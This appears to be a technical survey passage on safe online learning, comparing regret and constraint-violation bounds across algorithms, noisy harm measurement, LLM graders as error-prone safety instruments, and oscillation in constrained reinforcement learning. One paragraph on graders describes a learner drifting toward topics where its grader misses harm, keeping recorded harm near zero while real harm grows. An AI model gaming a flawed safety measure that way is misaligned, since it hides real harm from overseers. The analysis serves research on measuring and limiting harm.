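The factor $\lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}$ plays the same role as the dual variable in the primal-dual method, but it never decreases because $Q_t$ adds up clipped excesses, which are never negative.

Earlier methods that need a strictly safe action do not work with clipping, because clipping leaves no action with a negative excess. Clipping also requires exact measurements, because errors that average to zero no longer do so once the learner discards the negative ones. Aggarwal addresses this problem.

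The proof compares the learner with a fixed action that is safe in every round. That action's clipped excess is always zero, so the weight on harm never counts against it. Gradient descent, the procedure in step 4, has a regret of at most about $\sqrt{t}$ times the steepest slope it meets, and the slope here depends on the weight. Putting these facts together, Sinha and Vaze obtain, for every $t \le T$,

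$$\big(e^{\lambda Q_t} - 1\big) + \text{Regret}(t) \;\le\; \sqrt{t} + \lambda\sqrt{t}\; e^{\lambda Q_t}.$$

Since $\lambda\sqrt{t}$ is at most one half, the exponential on the left absorbs the one on the right:

$$\text{Regret}(t) \le \sqrt{t} + 1 - \tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_t}.$$

The regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{t}+1$. In scaled units it cannot be lower than $-t/2$ either, so $e^{\lambda Q_t}$ is at most of order $t$, and taking logarithms limits $Q_t$. At the end of the run the bound is

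$$Q_T \le 2\sqrt{T}\,\ln\big(2(1+2T)\big).$$

With a weight proportional to $Q_t$ itself, the same argument gives a larger violation, of order $T^{3/4}$, if regret is to stay at $\sqrt{T}$. This is because the error term on the right no longer shrinks to a fixed fraction of the term on the left.

The second inequality also links violation to regret. A large $Q_t$ forces the regret far below zero, so the learner's total loss must be much lower than any safe action's. For strongly convex losses, Sinha and Vaze use a quadratic potential and obtain regret of order $\log T$ with violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. If the regret is nonnegative at the end of the run, the violation also falls to order $\log T$.

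### Where the violations fall

Suppose a learner chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward equals the number, and the limit is one half in every round, although the learner is not told that it will stay fixed. If the learner starts at 1, its scaled excess is 0.25 per round. With $T = 10{,}000$, $\lambda$ is 0.005, so the weight on harm starts at about 0.005. The learner lowers its choice only when the weight exceeds 1, which happens when $Q_t$ passes $200 \ln 200$, or about 1,060.

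The learner chooses 1 in every round until it reaches that total in round 4,239. Its choices then fall towards one half over a few hundred rounds and stay close to it. If the run is planned for a million rounds, the weight rises more slowly, and the learner chooses 1 for about the first 60,800 rounds. This initial burst takes up 6% of the run instead of 42%, but it contains 14 times as many harmful rounds.

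These bursts reach half of the theorem's bound. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) likewise constructs a one-dimensional problem in which the exponential-weight algorithm incurs a violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so a tighter proof could not remove the logarithm from that algorithm's bound.

Sinha and Vaze tried the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The learner had to recognise legitimate transactions under the constraint that it give every fraudulent one a fraud probability close to 1. Giving a fraudulent transaction a low probability added to the violation. A small neural network, starting from random weights, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because a neural network's losses are not convex. The area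 under the curve also summarises the whole run, so it cannot show how many frauds the network missed while its weights were still nearly random.

These results apply only when some action is safe in every round. If every positive dose of a drug harms an occasional patient, and the program counts actual reactions, then only a dose of zero is certain to qualify. For learners with constraints but no losses, Sinha and Vaze relax the requirement so that some action need only meet the limit over every stretch of $S$ rounds. The guarantee is also weaker, because it bounds only window violation, to order $\sqrt{ST}$.

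### A bound for every round

The exponential-weight algorithm needs $T$ in advance to set $\lambda$, and in a planned run of 10,000 rounds its bound permits the maximum violation in each of the first 3,700. Sarkar and Sinha obtain their anytime bound with a $\lambda$ that shrinks over time:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\ln t + 1}\,\big(\ln(\ln t + 1) + 1\big)}.$$

A shrinking $\lambda$ would by itself reduce the penalty for past harm. To prevent this, the learner enlarges its running total whenever $\lambda$ falls:

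$$Q_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\lambda_t}\, Q_{t-1} + e_t^+(x_t).$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_t$ shows that the exponent $\lambda_t Q_t$ is the sum of all past violations, each multiplied by the $\lambda$ of its round. A violation in round 1 is multiplied by 1/4, and one in round 10,000 by about 1/4,250. The logarithms in the formula for $\lambda_t$ keep the sum of all $\lambda_t^2$ below 1/4. The proof relies on this bound for the exponential on the left to absorb the one on the right, as before.

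The resulting regret is at most $\sqrt{t}+1$ in scaled units, and the hard violation is at most $\ln(4t)/\lambda_t$. The table compares this violation bound with the fixed-length bound and with $t/2$, the largest violation possible in $t$ rounds.

| Rounds | Most violation possible | Bound of Sinha and Vaze, $T$ known | Bound of Sarkar and Sinha, every $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,119 | 45,000 |
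| 1 million | 500,000 | 30,400 | 865,000 |
| 10 million | 5 million | 111,000 | 3.5 million |
| 100 million | 50 million | 396,000 | 13.8 million |

The anytime bound drops below $t/2$ only at about 4.1 million rounds, so although it holds at every round, it rules out nothing before then. The older bound depends on the planned run length $T$, but it starts to rule out some outcomes sooner unless $T$ exceeds about four billion rounds.

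The weakness appears in the algorithm's behavior as well as in the proof. In the example with the limit of one half, the anytime algorithm with the theorem's parameters reaches 1 within a few rounds. After 10,000 rounds its weight on harm is about 0.001, and it keeps choosing 1 for about 1.2 million rounds.

When $T$ is unknown, the usual approach is the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm after periods of 1, 2, 4 rounds and so on. Yu and Neely also use restarts. Sarkar and Sinha reject the trick as wasteful because every restart discards what the algorithm has learned. They simulated routing through a network of 191 nodes, where the learner had to keep delays short while securing enough bandwidth. Over 1,600 rounds, their anytime algorithm had less regret and less violation than the doubling version, and it also did better than the algorithm that knew $T$. This is evidence about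 typical behaviour on one network, over a number of rounds for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The doubling trick has a lower violation bound than the anytime algorithm. After 20 periods, or about a million rounds, its bounds for the separate periods add up to roughly 63,000, compared with 890,000 for the anytime algorithm. Its total bound also grows more slowly in the long run, at order $\sqrt{t}\log t$, while the anytime bound grows faster by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log t}\,\log\log t$. The anytime algorithm has the better regret bound, about 1,025 compared with 2,490 for the doubling trick.

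As in Yu and Neely's method, though, restarts allow new harm late in the run. In the example, the restart at round 524,288 begins a burst of about 42,000 harmful rounds, long after the system had learned to stay near the limit. A designer who approves a system after half a million rounds of good behaviour would not expect this.

Two later results improve on some of these guarantees. Yu and colleagues also avoid both restarts and advance knowledge of $T$, and their regret falls to order $\log T$ for strongly convex losses. Sarkar and Sinha also show that if a learner can predict the next limit, its violation grows with the square root of the total squared prediction error instead of with $\sqrt{t}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

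### Remembering every limit

The exponential-weight algorithm records past harm only as a running total, whereas Vaze and Sinha's projection method keeps every limit revealed so far. After round $t$, the learner forms the set $S_t$ of all actions that satisfy these limits. It takes a gradient step to reduce the loss and then moves to the nearest point in $S_t$.

With this method, a violation occurs only when a new limit excludes the current action, and the learner never returns to an action that an earlier limit excluded. In the example, the learner chooses 1 in round 1, learns the limit, and then stays at or below one half. Its hard violation is 0.5 in original units, while that of the exponential-weight algorithm exceeds 2,100.

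In one dimension, the total violation is bounded by a constant. The permitted set is an interval, and each violation at distance $p$ from the new set shortens the interval by at least $p$. The distances therefore add up to at most $D$, and the violations to at most $GD$, regardless of how long the run lasts. Vaze and Sinha also prove constant bounds for some well-behaved shapes in higher dimensions, such as nested spheres. For general shapes, they at first had no universal bound for the projection method alone, so they had the learner switch to the exponential-weight algorithm if violations grew too large.

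*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, March 2026) proves that the projection method needs no such switch in two dimensions. Its violation is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, and its regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$. If $GD = 1$, the violation bound over 10,000 rounds is 86, compared with 4,239 for the exponential-weight bound in the same units.

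Their proof follows the area and the perimeter of the permitted region as it shrinks. Suppose a new limit lies at distance $p$ from the current action, and the line that cuts the action off crosses the old region along a chord of length $w$. The cut removes at least a triangle of area $\tfrac12 pw$, and it shortens the perimeter by at least

$$\sqrt{p^2 + \tfrac{w^2}{4}} - \tfrac{w}{2}.$$

The region loses a lot of perimeter when the chord is short and a lot of area when it is long. For long chords, the product of the two losses is at least a constant times $p^3$. The region's area and perimeter are limited, so the violations over $T$ rounds add up to at most order $T^{1/3}$.

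This method requires the learner to store every limit, and finding the nearest point that satisfies thousands of limits can take far longer than a gradient step. The learner must also observe the whole excess function after each round, because it cannot determine the boundary of $S_t$ from the harm done by its own action alone.

### Which lower bounds apply to every algorithm?

In March 2026 Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the projection method's violation in two dimensions is in fact constant. By July they had disproved this themselves. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct a problem in $d$ dimensions on which the method's violation is at least of order

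$$T^{(d-1)/(2d)}.$$

In two dimensions this is $T^{1/4}$, which leaves a gap below the upper bound of $T^{1/3}$.

The two-dimensional construction uses about $\sqrt{T}$ concentric circles with about $T^{1/4}$ points on each. The learner starts at a point on the outermost circle. A new limit cuts off that point by a distance of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the losses then move the learner to the next point, which another limit cuts off in the same way. After the last point on one circle, the sequence continues on the next circle inwards. Ignoring constants, a run of 10,000 rounds has 100 circles with 10 points each, giving 1,000 violations of size 0.01 and a total violation of 10.

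These violations are tiny and evenly spaced, about one every ten rounds throughout the run. The projection method's worst known case therefore differs from that of the exponential-weight algorithm, whose violations are concentrated in the early rounds, even though both papers measure the same sum.

In higher dimensions the lower bound approaches $\sqrt{T}$. The exponent of $T$ is 1/3 in three dimensions and 0.45 in ten, and it cannot exceed 1/2. Balasundaram and colleagues report that *Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) proves that the projection method's violation is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ in any dimension. This result removes the logarithm from the exponential-weight bound and makes switching between algorithms unnecessary in every dimension.

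These lower bounds all apply to a single algorithm. Lower bounds that hold for every algorithm are much weaker when the dimension is fixed. Sinha and Vaze prove that, for any learner, some problem makes both regret and hard violation at least of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the problem needs at least as many dimensions as rounds. A $d$-dimensional box of diameter 1, with sides of length $1/\sqrt{d}$, shows why dimension matters. In each of $d$ rounds, the opponent can pick an unused coordinate and require it to be at the end of its range farther from the learner's choice. Each violation is then at least of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. After $d$ rounds, the opponent has no unused coordinates left.

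In Balasundaram and colleagues' March paper, the best general lower bound on violation for learners with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ was still this $\sqrt{d}$, which doesn't grow with $T$. The July result rules out constant violation for the projection method in two or more dimensions, but another algorithm might still achieve it.

A designer can already accept more regret to reduce violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives a method with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In fixed dimension, its regret is of order $T^{\max(\beta, 1/2)}$ and its violation is of order $T^{1-\beta}$, up to logarithms. Raising $\beta$ from $1/2$ to $3/4$ lowers the violation from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{1/4}$ and raises the regret from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret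 rises from 100 to 1,000. Each round takes on the order of $T^d$ operations, or about 100 million before every action for two dimensions and 10,000 rounds.

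## Can violations be limited when harm is measured with noise?

The exponential weight and the projection method both need the exact excess after each round, which many systems never receive. Blood tests have measurement error, and a company that checks a sample of its chatbot's answers can only estimate how many caused harm. Aggarwal worked out what a learner can still guarantee under these conditions.

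In this model, the learner measures the slope of the loss, the slope of the excess, and the excess itself at the action it took in each round. Each measurement has an error that averages zero, and the learner knows an upper bound $\sigma$ on the standard deviation of the error in the measured excess.

The learner can tell from the slope which direction reduces harm, but not how far it has to move. For example, excesses of $x - 0.5$ and $x - 0.2$ have the same slope, but the first allows doses up to 0.5 and the second only up to 0.2. This ambiguity doesn't matter for the loss, because a constant added to every action's loss cancels out of the regret. But a constant added to the excess can change whether a round was safe, so even a learner with perfect slopes needs the noisy reading of the excess to judge safety.

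Sinha and Vaze's algorithm adds up only the positive excesses over the limit, so it counts noise as harm. If a learner stays exactly on the limit and the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the positive part of the measured excess averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, per round. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 10,000 safe rounds would produce a recorded violation of about 2,000.

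### Two worlds with the same readings

Aggarwal proves that no other way of processing the readings solves the problem in general. The proof uses two worlds in which the learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $x$. Let $\theta$ be the smaller of $\sigma$ and 0.5.

- In world A, the excess is always $x - \tfrac12$, and a fair coin decides whether the reading is too high or too low by $\theta$.
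- In world B, the reading is exact, but the excess itself is $x - \tfrac12 + \theta$ or $x - \tfrac12 - \theta$, again decided by a fair coin.

World A is like a drug that affects everybody equally but whose blood test is unreliable. World B is like a drug to which half of the patients react badly. In both, the learner reads $x - \tfrac12 \pm \theta$ and a slope of 1, so no learner can tell the worlds apart, however much data it collects, and any learner behaves the same way in both. But every action up to $\tfrac12$ is safe in world A, while only actions up to $\tfrac12 - \theta$ are safe in every round in world B.

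Take an action $x = \tfrac12 + y$ with $y$ between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. In world A, its regret against the action $\tfrac12$ is $-y$ per round. In world B, the coin goes against the learner half of the time and the excess is then $y + \theta$, so the expected hard violation is $(y+\theta)/2$. Adding the regret to twice the violation gives

$$-y + 2\cdot\frac{y+\theta}{2} = \theta.$$

Actions farther from $\tfrac12$ give a larger sum. Over $T$ rounds the regret in world A plus twice the hard violation in world B is therefore at least $\theta T$, and the larger of the two is at least $\theta T/3$. With noise of size 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this minimum is about 1,667. A learner that repeats one action gets these totals:

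| Action in every round | Regret in world A | Expected hard violation in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2,500 |

The inequality holds in each round separately, so experience does not help. The exponential-weight learner did most of its harm early and then settled near the limit, but in world B, a learner that keeps choosing 1/3 goes over the limit in about half of its rounds for as long as it runs.

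The result depends on counting realised rather than average harm, since the average excess at $x = \tfrac12$ in world B is zero. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) use average harm in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. If the learner sees the harm of every action after each round, their algorithm keeps both regret and hard violation to order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithms, where $C$ is the total drift in average harm. $C$ is zero in world B, where the average harm is constant. They also point out that counting realised harm would make the violation grow in proportion to $T$ even for the best strategy.

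### When the learner knows the noise

Manufacturers often publish an instrument's error distribution. A learner that knows it can tell worlds A and B apart, so Aggarwal constructs other pairs of worlds for Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation. Their limits differ in the largest possible shift, which determines the actions that are safe in every round.

In the simplest pair, the limit is constant in one world and shifts by $\pm s$ in the other. The shifts raise the variance of the readings from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + s^2$. With $T$ readings, a learner can estimate the variance to within roughly $\sigma^2/\sqrt{T}$, so it misses shifts smaller than about $\sigma T^{-1/4}$. Over the whole run, such shifts can cost it order $T^{3/4}$ in regret or hard violation. Other pairs also agree in variance and in the averages of higher powers, known as moments, which allows larger shifts to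 go unnoticed. If the first three moments agree, the cost rises to order $T^{7/8}$, and if the first five agree, to $T^{11/12}$. Matching more moments as $T$ grows gives a minimum of order

$$T\left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2$$

for any fixed $\sigma$. No learner can therefore keep both regret and hard violation to order $T^{0.99}$, although a slower-than-linear rate such as $T/\log T$ remains possible.

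The constants are very small, so this theorem excludes much less in practice than the first one. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the proved minimum is about 2 for 10,000 rounds and about 110 for a million. It exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ only after about 200 million rounds. The proof also requires unbounded noise, because with bounded noise the most extreme readings can reveal the largest shift.

### A running balance that resets at zero

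Window violation is easier to control because it lets positive and negative errors cancel. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the errors in 10,000 readings typically add up to only about 50. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, uses this in four steps per round:

1. It computes a weight on harm from its current balance, $w_t = \alpha\,(e^{\alpha Q_{t-1}} - 1)$, with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.
2. It takes its action, receives the three readings, and moves its next action against the slope of the loss plus $w_t$ times the slope of the excess.
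3. It cuts off extreme readings of the excess at $\pm 1/\alpha$, so that a single wild error cannot dominate the balance.
4. It updates the balance with the resulting reading $\bar e_t$ and a small deduction $r_t$:

$$Q_t = \max(0,\ Q_{t-1} + \bar e_t - r_t).$$

This balance is the same as the one used to compute window violation, except for the noise, the cut-off and the deduction. Noise often pushes it below zero, so resets are frequent. The weight is zero when the balance is zero, which keeps the effect of these resets small in the proof. The deduction adapts a technique from Yu and colleagues, whose balance for randomly varying constraints has no reset.

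LEDGER's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its expected window violation is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. It needs an action that meets the limit in every round, but that action need not be strictly safe. If $T$ is unknown, restarting LEDGER after periods of doubling length preserves both rates. The penalty on harm starts at zero and may return to zero after a long safe stretch, so a burst of violations can come early or late. The theorem limits the burst's expected size in either case.

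That size is also the capacity of the reserve needed to cover the overspending. If the learner chooses $\tfrac12$ throughout in world B, its excess goes up or down by 0.5 at random, and the expected window violation over 10,000 rounds is about 60. A battery with a capacity somewhat above 60 would usually be enough, even though the hard violation is about 2,500. The theorem applies only to the expected capacity, so a designer has to allow for worse runs, though at most one run in ten can need more than ten times the expected amount.

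For short runs, the proved capacity is too large to be useful. With the problem's constants and $\sigma$ all set to 1, Aggarwal's bound for 10,000 rounds is 11,282, which is above the maximum possible value of 10,000. The bound first falls below the maximum at 12,607 rounds, and for a million rounds it is 13% of the maximum. Aggarwal warns against using these bounds as safety certificates for runs of moderate length. LEDGER also depends on the stated noise level. If the designer sets $\sigma$ to 8 to be cautious, the bound is uninformative until about 190,000 rounds, and if the true noise is larger than stated, the theorem gives no guarantee.

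### Why the logarithm stays

A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the growth rate. Aggarwal shows this with two more worlds that have a fixed limit and Gaussian noise. In the first, the excess is $\rho(x-1)$, every action is safe, and action 1 is the best. In the second, the excess is $\rho x$ and only action 0 is safe. Both have slope $\rho$, and their readings differ only by the constant $\rho$.

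To keep regret near $\sqrt{T}$ in the first world, the learner can hold back in only a tiny share of its rounds, so it must be almost certain of danger before it does. That certainty requires more evidence, and in the second world the learner causes harm while it gathers it. If $W$ is the highest expected window violation that a learner allows in any world, its worst regret is at least

$$\frac{T}{4}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{4W^2}{\sigma^2 T}\right).$$

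For $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, limiting window violation to 25 means regret of at least 920, and raising the limit to 50 lowers that minimum to 46. If the limit of 50 grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, it reaches 500 at a million rounds, and the minimum regret grows a hundredfold to about 4,580. To keep regret at 1,000, the learner would have to allow a window violation of at least 587 instead of 500, a difference due to the logarithm. The same bound applies even to terminal violation, the most lenient measure.

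### Assumptions that avoid the result

If the limit is fixed, every reading refers to the same function and the errors average out, which is enough to avoid the linear growth of hard violation. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives an algorithm that keeps hard violation, again measured by average harm, to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, without knowing any safe action in advance. The algorithm tries actions that could plausibly be safe given the data so far. If its violations shrink in step with its uncertainty, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, half of the total falls in the first quarter of the run.

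A learner that knows a strictly safe action can, with high probability, avoid ever violating a fixed linear limit, even when its readings are noisy. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) prove this in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. When the limit varies at random, their guarantee covers only the expected excess over the limit.

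Knowing a strictly safe action is not enough to keep both regret and hard violation low if the limit can shift. With noise of size 0.25, action 0 stays at least 0.25 below the limit in both world A and world B. Even a learner that knows this incurs regret or hard violation of at least 833 over 10,000 rounds.

*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the harm that actually occurs, which varies from patient to patient. The method requires knowing that a dose of zero is harmless and how widely toxicity can vary, and it limits the probability of exceeding the toxicity threshold in each round. Regret can stay near $\sqrt{T}$ because the comparison policy must leave the same safety margin for random variation in toxicity.

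### When the instrument is a grader

Language models that grade other models' answers are now the main way to evaluate safety at scale, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026). Part of these graders' error is random. In an experiment reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models graded answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and about 45% of the variance in scores came from the graders' inconsistency.

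The first of Aggarwal's proofs allows only one reading per round, so it does not apply when each answer is graded more than once. Two independent gradings of the same answer would disagree half the time in world A and never in world B. If the noise is Gaussian, though, averaging a fixed number of gradings only reduces the noise, and the near-linear bound still applies with a smaller constant.

Different graders also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten graders had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders would. At that correlation, even a thousand graders would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

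Systematic error is worse because LEDGER's guarantee also fails under it, since the theorem requires errors that average zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each model grading essays erred consistently in its own direction, so repeated grading made the scores more precise without correcting them. A grader that understates harm by 0.01 per round misses 100 units of harm over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 units over a million. Window violation can then grow in proportion to $T$ as well.

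If a designer knows how often the grader errs, a simple correction is available. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates two rates from a small set of answers with known correct labels: the share of real failures that the grader flags, $p$, and the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake, $q$. An allowance of $a$ for real failures then corresponds to a limit on flagged answers of

$$q + (p - q)\,a.$$

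With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.05$ and an allowance of 1%, the limit is 5.85%. Without the correction, even a harmless system would fail, because the grader would flag 5% of its answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same bias in measured accuracy, which is overestimated when true accuracy is low and underestimated when it is high.

The correction works only if the two error rates stay the same across the answers the learner might give. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six models as graders and found them less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on open violence. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe. All six predate the current generation of models, which may grade more consistently.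 Alloula and colleagues tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety departed from their built-in assumptions. If a grader misses more harm on some topics than on others, a learner that seeks reward with little recorded harm may drift towards those topics. Its balance would then stay near zero while real harm accumulates.

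## How does averaging hide harm in reinforcement learning?

A learner that measures harm perfectly can still cause a lot of it without breaking its limit, because the limit may apply only to an average. The standard CMDP limit caps the expected total cost of an episode:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\Big) \le \xi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$ and $\xi$ is the threshold. The formula adds up the costs within an episode and averages the total over random outcomes. Researchers often also average across episodes when they assess the learning process, because the learner changes its policy from one episode to the next. A round is now a whole episode, so $T$ counts episodes.

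Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard in episodes of 50 steps. Each step in the pedestrian area costs 1, and the expected cost per episode may be at most 5. The total cost is 5 whether the robot spends five steps in a row among the pedestrians or enters the edge of their area for one step at five separate times.

Averaging over episodes can hide more harm. If a policy keeps the robot out of the area in nine episodes out of ten but leaves it there for all 50 steps of the tenth, the expected cost is still 5, so the policy meets the limit.

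While it learns, the robot may also alternate between a policy with an expected cost of 10 and one with an expected cost of 0. The average over episodes is again 5, although every second policy breaks the limit. Theorists who object to averaging have mostly studied this last kind of averaging, across successive policies.

### Weak and strong violation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied learners that start without knowing the rewards, the costs or how actions change the state. They defined two measures, which later papers call weak and strong violation:

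$$\text{weak} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(C(\pi_t) - \xi\big), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ C(\pi_t) - \xi\big).$$

If there are several limits, each measure is the largest of their sums. Strong violation is hard violation applied to expected costs, and weak violation is terminal violation except that it can be negative. Over 1,000 episodes, the alternating robot has a weak violation of 0 and a strong violation of 2,500. The robot that spends one episode in ten entirely among pedestrians has a strong violation of 0, because $C(\pi)$ already averages over random outcomes.

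Regret also has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, which makes its regret negative and offsets the regret from poor episodes. Strong regret counts only the episodes in which the learner earns less than the best safe policy.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bound on strong violation also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If strong violation is at most 100, no more than 1,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, whereas the same bound on weak violation would not limit the number of such episodes.

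Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Before every episode, two of them solve a linear program whose variables describe how often the policy will visit each state and take each action there. These two keep strong regret and strong violation to order $\sqrt{T}$. The other two put a penalty weight on harm, as the primal-dual learners did, and have bounds of the same order only for the weak measures. Those weak bounds hold at every episode up to $T$, so the running total of weak violation never climbs far above $\sqrt{T}$, but strong violation may still grow in proportion to $T$. Efroni and colleagues believed this gap came from the penalty method itself and that a better proof would not close it.

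Linear programs take a lot of computation to solve in large problems. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the first algorithm's program has on the order of 200 million variables. The second algorithm reduces this to about 200,000, but its bound contains a much larger constant term. With five states, five actions and five steps, that term is about 2.3 million, compared with 4,500 for the first algorithm, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. Most practical systems therefore use weighted penalties for constraint violations instead of linear programs.

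The weak measure is also still used. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that even temporary unsafe actions during training can cause accidents. But their definition of violation adds up the amounts by which episodes exceed or fall below the limit, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, and only the final total is set to zero if negative.

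### Why training swings between too safe and unsafe

The best policy under a limit on average harm usually randomizes between actions, but if harm instead carries a fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal. In the earlier example with a fast, harmful action and a safe one, the best policy within the limit takes the fast action with probability 0.1. With a fixed penalty, the learner always takes the fast action if the penalty is below 1 and never takes it if the penalty is above 1.

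Many reinforcement learning algorithms change these probabilities gradually. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the fast action in episode $t$, and let $x_t = \ln\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$. A common form of the primal-dual method, applied to this example, is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(1-\lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta(p_t - 0.1)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ rises whenever the probability $p_t$ is above 0.1, and $p_t$ rises whenever $\lambda_t$ is below 1, so both overshoot these values. When $p_t$ rises past 0.1, $\lambda_t$ is near zero, so $p_t$ keeps rising. It peaks at about 0.57 when $\lambda_t$ reaches 1. Because $p_t$ is still above 0.1, $\lambda_t$ continues to rise, to about 2. The probability then falls past 0.1 to about 0.0003 before rising again. If the learner starts with $p_1 = 0.5$ and a multiplier of zero, the first peak in $p_t$ is higher, at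 0.72.

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, a full cycle takes about 3,000 episodes. The policy breaks the limit for about 750 consecutive episodes and stays below it for the other 2,200 or so. Each cycle adds about 200 to strong violation and almost nothing to weak violation. Over a million episodes, strong violation reaches about 67,000. A step size of 0.1 makes the cycles ten times shorter but leaves the height of the peaks and the total strong violation about the same.

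Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations in their 2024 paper. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They made the rewards and constraints conflict because most policies would probably have met the limit easily if the two had been drawn independently. They tried six settings of each algorithm, reported the best and averaged the results over five runs.

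The plain primal-dual method did better than the regularised one on the weak measures. It sometimes got more reward than the best safe policy, but did so by running unsafe episodes. On the strong measures it did worse, and its policies kept breaking the limit throughout the simulation. A higher learning rate made the policies swing faster but did not make the swings smaller. The plotted totals can appear to level off, but Müller and colleagues inferred that they grow linearly because the swings in the individual policies did not shrink.

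Designers can obtain a guarantee from an oscillating method by storing every policy and deploying one chosen at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the limit only on average over the random choice. In the two-action example, about a quarter of the stored policies break the limit, some by nearly a factor of six.

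### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues' 2024 algorithm adds two terms to the plain method. One rewards randomness in the policy, measured by its entropy, and the other shrinks the price slightly in every episode. In the example the updates become

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(1-\lambda_t - \tau x_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t + \eta(p_t - 0.1)\big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. Near the resting point, the size of the swings shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/(\eta\tau)$ episodes.

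Average harm then settles above the limit, as it does with Mahdavi and colleagues' shrinking multiplier. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the swings shrink by that factor every 10,000 episodes and the probability settles at 0.110. With $\tau = 0.1$, they shrink ten times faster, but the probability settles at 0.213. A fixed $\tau$ therefore replaces oscillating harm with a small permanent excess, and strong violation still grows in proportion to $T$.

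Müller and colleagues avoid linear growth by choosing a smaller $\tau$ for longer runs, of order $T^{-1/7}$. This gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong regret and strong violation, both of order $T^{0.93}$. The average bound per episode shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, the total bound for a million episodes is about 380,000, and it takes more than $10^{14}$ episodes before the theorem rules out the possibility that every episode exceeds the limit by 0.1. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings for their simulations by hand, because the theorem's values would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

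Two other methods achieve order $\sqrt{T}$ on both strong measures. A year earlier, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had added a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Because this penalizes large overshoots much more than small ones, the learner no longer jumps between extremes. In the two-action example, with a penalty weight of 10 and full knowledge of rewards and harms, it would choose a probability of 0.2 in the first episode and exactly 0.1 from the second onward.

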